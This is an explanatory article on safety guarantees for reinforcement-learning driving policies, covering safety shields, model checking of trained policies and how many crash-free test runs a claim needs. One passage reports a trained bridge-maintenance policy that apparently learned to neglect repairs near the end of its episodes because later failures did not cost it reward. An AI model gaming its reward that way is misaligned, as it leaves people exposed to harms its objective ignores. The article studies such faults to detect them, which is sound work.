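The group tested the method on five small tasks, with 100 training runs for each setting. In the "crossroads" task, which contains no traffic, the agent chooses between a safe route and a more rewarding one on which it may slip into danger. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With the default adaptive shield, it was never unsafe but earned about half as much reward. In another task, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes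 from 99.2% to 3.9%. With that shield the agent earned a reward of 8.27, compared with 19.86 with a shield given the true probabilities.

The default method for estimating intervals has no guarantee with finite data. A method that does have one needed more data, and its intervals sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find an action within the risk limit. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the default shield had a risk limit of 5% per action, but the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Robust shields were not always safer than optimistic ones in this task. The agent often found an imperfect route early and gathered most of its data there. That route then looked safer than less familiar ones, so the robust shield kept the agent on it.

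### Can a shield learn a safety estimate without a model?

Some shields estimate the danger of each action directly from experience, much as Q-learning estimates reward. Their guarantees depend on how accurate this estimate is.

Goodall and Belardinelli designed RECREG in three versions:

- **Known model.** The shield computes the risks exactly, so the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- **Learned model.** The shield estimates the transition probabilities from experience. The guarantee holds with high probability once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough.
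- **No model.** The shield learns the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The estimate converges to the correct value with unlimited training, but the theorem does not say how much training is enough.

The number of tries needed for the learned model is proportional to (H/ε)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and ε is the permitted error in risk. With H = 10 and ε = 0.0001, (H/ε)² alone is 10 billion. Both learning versions assume that any excessive danger becomes visible within H steps. All three versions require the backup policy to be safe enough from the starting state.

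RECREG met its safety targets in almost all the grid worlds and similar small tasks, and most of its failures were in the larger ones. The experiments with the video game Seaquest and simulated robots used a neural network to predict what would happen next, so the safety argument there depends on how accurate those predictions are.

*ProSh* also works without a model. It learns a critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and uses this estimate to manage a risk budget. If Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, the expected cost can exceed the budget by at most

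2Δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, the excess can be up to 200Δ. To keep it below 0.0001, the critic's error must be below 0.0000005 everywhere, including in states that the agent has hardly ever visited. It is hard to see how anyone could verify this for a neural network.

The bound also applies to discounted cost, which is different from the probability of a crash. With γ = 0.99, a crash after 100 steps counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. In six simulated robot tasks, ProSh mostly stayed within its cost limits, with occasional small violations.

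Most of these methods have not been tried on driving, even in simulation. The table shows what each guarantee depends on and where the method was tested.

| Method | The guarantee depends on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Shield in the 2019 follow-up (Bouton and colleagues) | A correct traffic model and exact sensing | Simulated left turns |
| Robust shield (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | Correct intervals, and known transitions or a known minimum probability | Pac-Man, a grid world and media streaming |
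| Adaptive shield (Brorholt and colleagues) | Known transitions and enough data | Five small tasks, none with road traffic |
| RECREG (Goodall and Belardinelli) | A known model, enough tries or a converged estimate | Grid worlds, video games and simulated robots |
| *ProSh* | The critic's largest error | Simulated robots |

### Is a guarantee on a wrong model worse than none?

One criticism of model-based guarantees is that they give a false sense of security. A figure such as 0.9999 describes the car in a particular model, but it can be mistaken for a fact about the real car. In the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shield built on observed frequencies broke its limit even though its calculation was correct for the learned model.

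The main reply is that a traffic model makes its assumptions explicit, so people can test them. If drivers in a model fail to give way once in 1,000 encounters, but researchers record 30 failures in 10,000 real encounters instead of about ten, they know the model is too optimistic without waiting for a crash. A policy trained only with a crash penalty also depends on how the simulated drivers behaved, but it provides no crash probability to recalculate when the assumptions change. A car can also test some assumptions as it drives by checking observed motion against the model, as Fulton and Platzer proposed in 2018.

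These tests cover only what the model includes. For example, recording how often drivers give way will not reveal that the model has no cyclists. Robust intervals don't help either, since they allow for errors in the model's probabilities but not for missing road users.

The reply is convincing only if someone runs the tests. Bouton and colleagues did not test their assumptions about drivers in either of their 2019 studies, because the simulated traffic followed the model's own rules. They would have needed recordings of real traffic for that.

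## How can a trained policy be checked, and how much testing does a claim need?

An engineer can also check a finished policy without restricting it, either by calculating its crash probability on a traffic model or by letting it drive many times and counting the crashes. The calculated probability is only as accurate as the traffic model. Counting crashes on real roads doesn't depend on a model, but confirming that a policy meets a strict limit on crash probability takes a very large number of trips.

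### From a policy to a Markov chain

A traffic model leaves the choice of action open. Once a trained policy makes every choice, only chance decides what happens next, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities for the next state. The crash probability c(s) from each state s follows from

c(s) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) · c(s′)

where π(s) is the policy's action, c is 1 after a crash and c is 0 after a completed turn. If several solutions fit, the smallest one is correct. This is the value-iteration update without the maximum, since the policy has already made the choice.

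If a car edges forward twice and then waits for a clear road, its action depends on how many times it has already edged forward. The model therefore needs three versions of the blocked state.

| State | Action | Crash probability from here |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, two moves made | Wait | 0 |
| Blocked, one move made | Edge forward | 0.00005 |
| Blocked, no moves made | Edge forward | 0.00005 + 0.99995 × 0.00005 = 0.0000999975 |

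The whole trip therefore has a crash probability just under the limit of 0.0001.

Unlike a shield's check of a single action, this calculation includes the later actions that the policy actually takes, so it accounts for small risks that add up. The same method gives the probability of completing the turn. The result holds only for the fixed policy that was checked, so the engineer has to repeat the check after any further training.

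### How large a problem can the tools handle?

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that does this for neural networks. It starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, and adds only the states that can follow that action. It repeats this for each new state, then passes the finished chain to the model checker Storm. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers doesn't matter.

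How much fixing the policy shrinks the model depends on the problem. A taxi model with 8,576 states shrank to 252 because the trained policy kept to a few routes. In a grid world where an agent avoids two moving obstacles, the obstacles' random movements still made almost every state reachable. On a 10 × 10 grid, fixing the policy reduced the transitions from 119 million to 29 million but left a million states. Having fewer transitions made the check possible on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. An 11 × 11 grid, with 1.8 million states, took 65 minutes to build and five to check, and the attempt on a 12 × 12 grid failed.

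Traffic probably resembles the obstacles more than the taxi. Bouton and colleagues' joint model of the learning car, another car and a pedestrian has about 23 million states. Building its chain at the speed achieved on the 11 × 11 grid would take about 14 hours and need much more memory than that laptop had. The tool also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory of earlier steps.

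Many policies choose their actions at random, with learned probabilities. COOL-MC at first checked such a policy as if it always took its most likely action, which can hide a danger. Suppose the car at the blocked road waits with probability 0.99 and turns with probability 0.01 at each step. The simplified check assumes the car always waits, so it gives a crash probability of zero. But the car turns before the road clears in 4.8% of trips, and one in a hundred of those turns ends in a crash. The true crash probability is therefore 0.00048, almost five times the limit.

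Gross and Spieker (2024) removed this fault in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* by including every action the policy might take, weighted by its probability. In a video game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the simplified check gave a collision probability of 0, and the full check gave 1. The full check covered five times as many states and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half.

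A check can also reveal why a policy is unsafe. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges for 20 simulated years. The policy let a bridge fail with probability 3.5%, although the safest possible policy would have avoided failure entirely. When Gross altered the policy's input so that it always appeared to be in the last four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The policy had apparently learned to neglect repairs near the end of the 20 years, because failures after that period would not reduce its reward. A driving policy trained in short episodes could similarly learn to ignore dangers beyond the end of an episode.

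### What can an engineer do when the check fails?

A policy that fails a check can be retrained with a different reward, but the new policy may fail too. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) tried to repair the existing policy instead. They used the Markov chain to find every state in which the policy's action led directly to a violation. They then had a language model suggest a different action for each of these states and checked the altered policy with Storm.

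For a simulated cleaning robot, these changes reduced the probability of running out of energy from 60% to 41%. Switching to the policy's second choice instead raised it to 66%. The method can repair a mistake only if a different action one step before the violation can still correct it. When a car enters a junction too fast, the mistake may have happened several seconds earlier.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) replaces training with a language model that writes all the numbers in a small neural network. Storm then checks the network. If it fails, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and tries again. All 24 runs produced a network that met its requirement, on models of up to 14,551 states.

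One of those runs shows why the whole trip needs checking. A simulated taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. The initial network chose an optimal action in 38% of states but met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. The language model then corrected the network's choices until 98.4% were optimal, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0, because a single wrong action on the taxi's usual route is enough to violate it. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed this.

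The check covers only the task described in the model. Six networks were written for a taxi with two jobs, and all six completed both jobs with certainty. When Gross added a third job, two of the networks never completed it.

### Two faults in a motorway planner

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (König, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of model checking on software intended for production cars. The software was the behaviour planner of a motorway driving system that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing. The planner is hand-written code that decides when to accelerate, brake or change lanes. The group checked the part that decides on moves into the faster lane, more than 1,000 lines of code. Their program translates the code into a formal model automatically, so developers can repeat the check after each change.

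The traffic model has three straight lanes. Once a second, each of the other cars may choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s² and may start or abandon a lane change. The main restriction is that their moves must always leave the self-driving car able to avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 m/s². The model contains no probabilities. The model checker, nuXmv, searches for a sequence of permitted moves in which the self-driving car hits a car in front. If it finds one, it returns that sequence as a counterexample.

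It found two faults:

- **A hidden braking car.** The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. In the counterexample, that car speeds up and moves out of the lane while a car further ahead brakes hard. The planner treats the road as clearing, accelerates, and causes a crash. Tracking two or three cars ahead would not solve this, because a longer row of cars could hide the danger in the same way.
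- **A double merge.** The planner looked no further than the neighbouring lane. It decided to move into the middle lane, which seemed free, and waited two seconds before doing so. Meanwhile a car from the far lane moved into the same space.

The group confirmed both crashes by replaying them in a simulator with the full driving software. They thought ordinary testing could also have found the faults, but with considerably more effort.

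The search slows as the number of cars grows. Looking for crashes within a limited number of steps took about 20 minutes with ten other cars. Proving that no crash is possible requires an unlimited search, which took between one and seven hours with two other cars and 5.7 days with four. Some earlier runs continued for weeks without finishing.

The model also assumes perfect sensors. The group fixed both faults in a simplified planner of about 100 lines and then proved that it could not cause such a crash in the model. However, they wrote that it is unclear what such a proof means for the real system. A counterexample is easier to interpret because engineers can replay it. They considered their method infeasible for deep neural networks at present.

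### Checking the problem before training

Some faults are easier to find before training starts. *CommonUppRoad* (2024) connects CommonRoad, a collection of driving scenarios and tools, to UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters. The user describes the scenario and the goal in Python, and the program builds the formal model.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) extends it and tests it on a car that has to turn left at a junction while avoiding another vehicle. Before training, UPPAAL estimates how far the positions the car's software uses can drift from the true ones. It also checks whether any safe path to the goal exists, since training is pointless if there is none. It can then compute a shield that keeps the car safe however the other vehicle moves within the model.

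The sensing check matters because a shield computed from coarse data can fail. Gu halved how often the software read its sensors in one test and kept only one decimal place in another. In both cases, the shielded car sometimes came closer to the other vehicle than the safe distance. With four decimal places and the more frequent readings, this did not happen in 100 simulations. Looking for a safe path took less than 3 seconds, and computing the shield took 35 seconds. But in the original version of the tool, the time to compute a shield grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

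Gu also applied the model checker to the reward. If the reward penalizes every step of waiting and a permanent obstacle blocks the only route, a car may eventually score higher by ramming the obstacle than by waiting behind it. Gu's solution is a reward automaton, a small state machine that switches between reward rules. In normal driving, separate scores for safety, comfort and progress all rise. When the car gets too close to something, the safety score falls and the other two stop rising. UPPAAL can check that the weighted total is never above zero while the car is too close.

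A check like this can expose a badly chosen penalty before training, but it does not turn the reward into a limit on crashes.

### How many runs without a crash are enough?

Many policies and simulators are too complex for an exact calculation, so statistical model checking runs the model many times and estimates the probability from the outcomes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version called Deep Statistical Model Checking, in which a neural network chooses the actions. Its developers tried it on the simple driving task of reaching a goal without hitting a wall, according to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021).

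Suppose a policy completes n independent runs without a crash. If its crash probability is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the crash probability is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

A policy with a higher crash probability would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record.

| Crash probability to rule out | Runs needed without a crash |
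|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.0003 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion |

In a 2019 study by Bouton and colleagues, the constrained policy completed 10,000 runs of each scenario without a crash. This supports the claim that the crash probability is below 0.03%, but that bound is three times the limit they had set. The 100 crash-free simulations in Gu's experiment support only a bound of 3%.

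A policy can meet the limit and still fail the test. The car that edges forward twice has a calculated crash probability within the limit, but only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a crash. Even a policy with half the permitted risk would crash at least once in 78% of such tests. To pass nine times out of ten, a policy needs a crash probability of about 1 in 285,000.

One crash does not refute the claim, but with one crash in n runs, the upper limit on the crash probability is about 4.7/n, so supporting 0.0001 takes about 47,000 runs. The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because extending a test until it passes makes the result look better than it is. Testing many versions and reporting only the successful one has the same effect. Of 20 policies with a crash probability of exactly 0.0001, one would on average pass the 30,000-run test by luck.

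The runs must also be independent and represent the traffic the car will meet. Replaying the same 50 scenes 200 times each gives 10,000 runs but much less evidence than 10,000 different scenes.

Testing 30,000 turns on real roads is feasible, since a hundred cars that each make ten such turns a day would need a month. At the same rate per car, three billion turns would take a thousand cars more than 800 years. König and colleagues turned to model checking partly because proving safety through test drives alone might take "ludicrous amounts of driving".

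### Making rare crashes common in a test

In a fast simulator, even 3 billion runs may be affordable. They would cost less than $6,000 at 400 metres per run and Gigaflow's price per kilometre. More detailed simulators can be far slower, in which case engineers can use rare-event simulation to get the same information from fewer runs.

Importance sampling can speed up testing as well as training. For the car that edges forward twice, an engineer could raise the crash risk of each move from 0.00005 to 0.005. About 100 of 10,000 runs would then end in a crash. Counting each as roughly a hundredth of a crash would give an estimated crash risk near 0.0001 per run, with a typical error of 10%. Ordinary simulation would need a million runs for the same accuracy.

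Splitting leaves the probabilities alone and divides the path to a crash into stages. Suppose one trip in 100 leads to emergency braking, and one emergency braking in 100 ends in a crash:

1. The engineer simulates 10,000 trips and saves the state of the simulator at each of the roughly 100 emergency brakings.
2. The simulator restarts 10,000 times from those saved states, with new random events each time. About 100 of these runs end in a crash.
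3. Multiplying the two measured frequencies, 0.01 and 0.01, gives a crash probability of 0.0001.

Each frequency has a typical error of about 10%, so the product has an error of about 14%, or somewhat more because many restarts share the same saved state. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 runs instead of 20,000 to reach that accuracy.

Both methods assume that the simulated traffic is realistic and that the engineer knows how crashes happen. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the car hits them before it can brake, the crash never passes through the emergency-braking stage, and the second set of runs will not include it. Importance sampling similarly misses a danger whose probability nobody thought to raise. A model checker can help engineers choose which situations to test. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) represents driving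 situations as states of a Markov chain and computes the probability of failure from each to identify the riskiest.

### What would the limit mean on the road?

A car exactly at the limit that makes ten left turns and drives 50 kilometres a day would crash about once every 1,000 days, or 50,000 kilometres, from left turns alone. By the benchmarks that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, that is almost 17 times as often as the average driver in the United States (one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres), but half as often as human drivers in San Francisco (one crash per 24,800 kilometres). Much of the gap between the benchmarks probably comes from San Francisco's busier streets and from different definitions of a crash.

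Suppose a designer wants to match the national figure and allows left turns to cause a tenth of all crashes. The limit would then be about 1 crash in 1.7 million turns, and a test would need 5 million turns without a crash.

A large fleet drives enough miles to measure ordinary crash rates well. Over the 200 million miles that Waymo reports, drivers at the national average would have about 390 police-reported crashes, enough to estimate a rate to within about 5%. A fair comparison with human drivers also needs similar roads and the same crash-reporting rules.

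Deaths are much rarer. Unlike the draft UN regulation, the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 40 kilometres per hour, Waymo's 200 million miles equal about 8 million hours.
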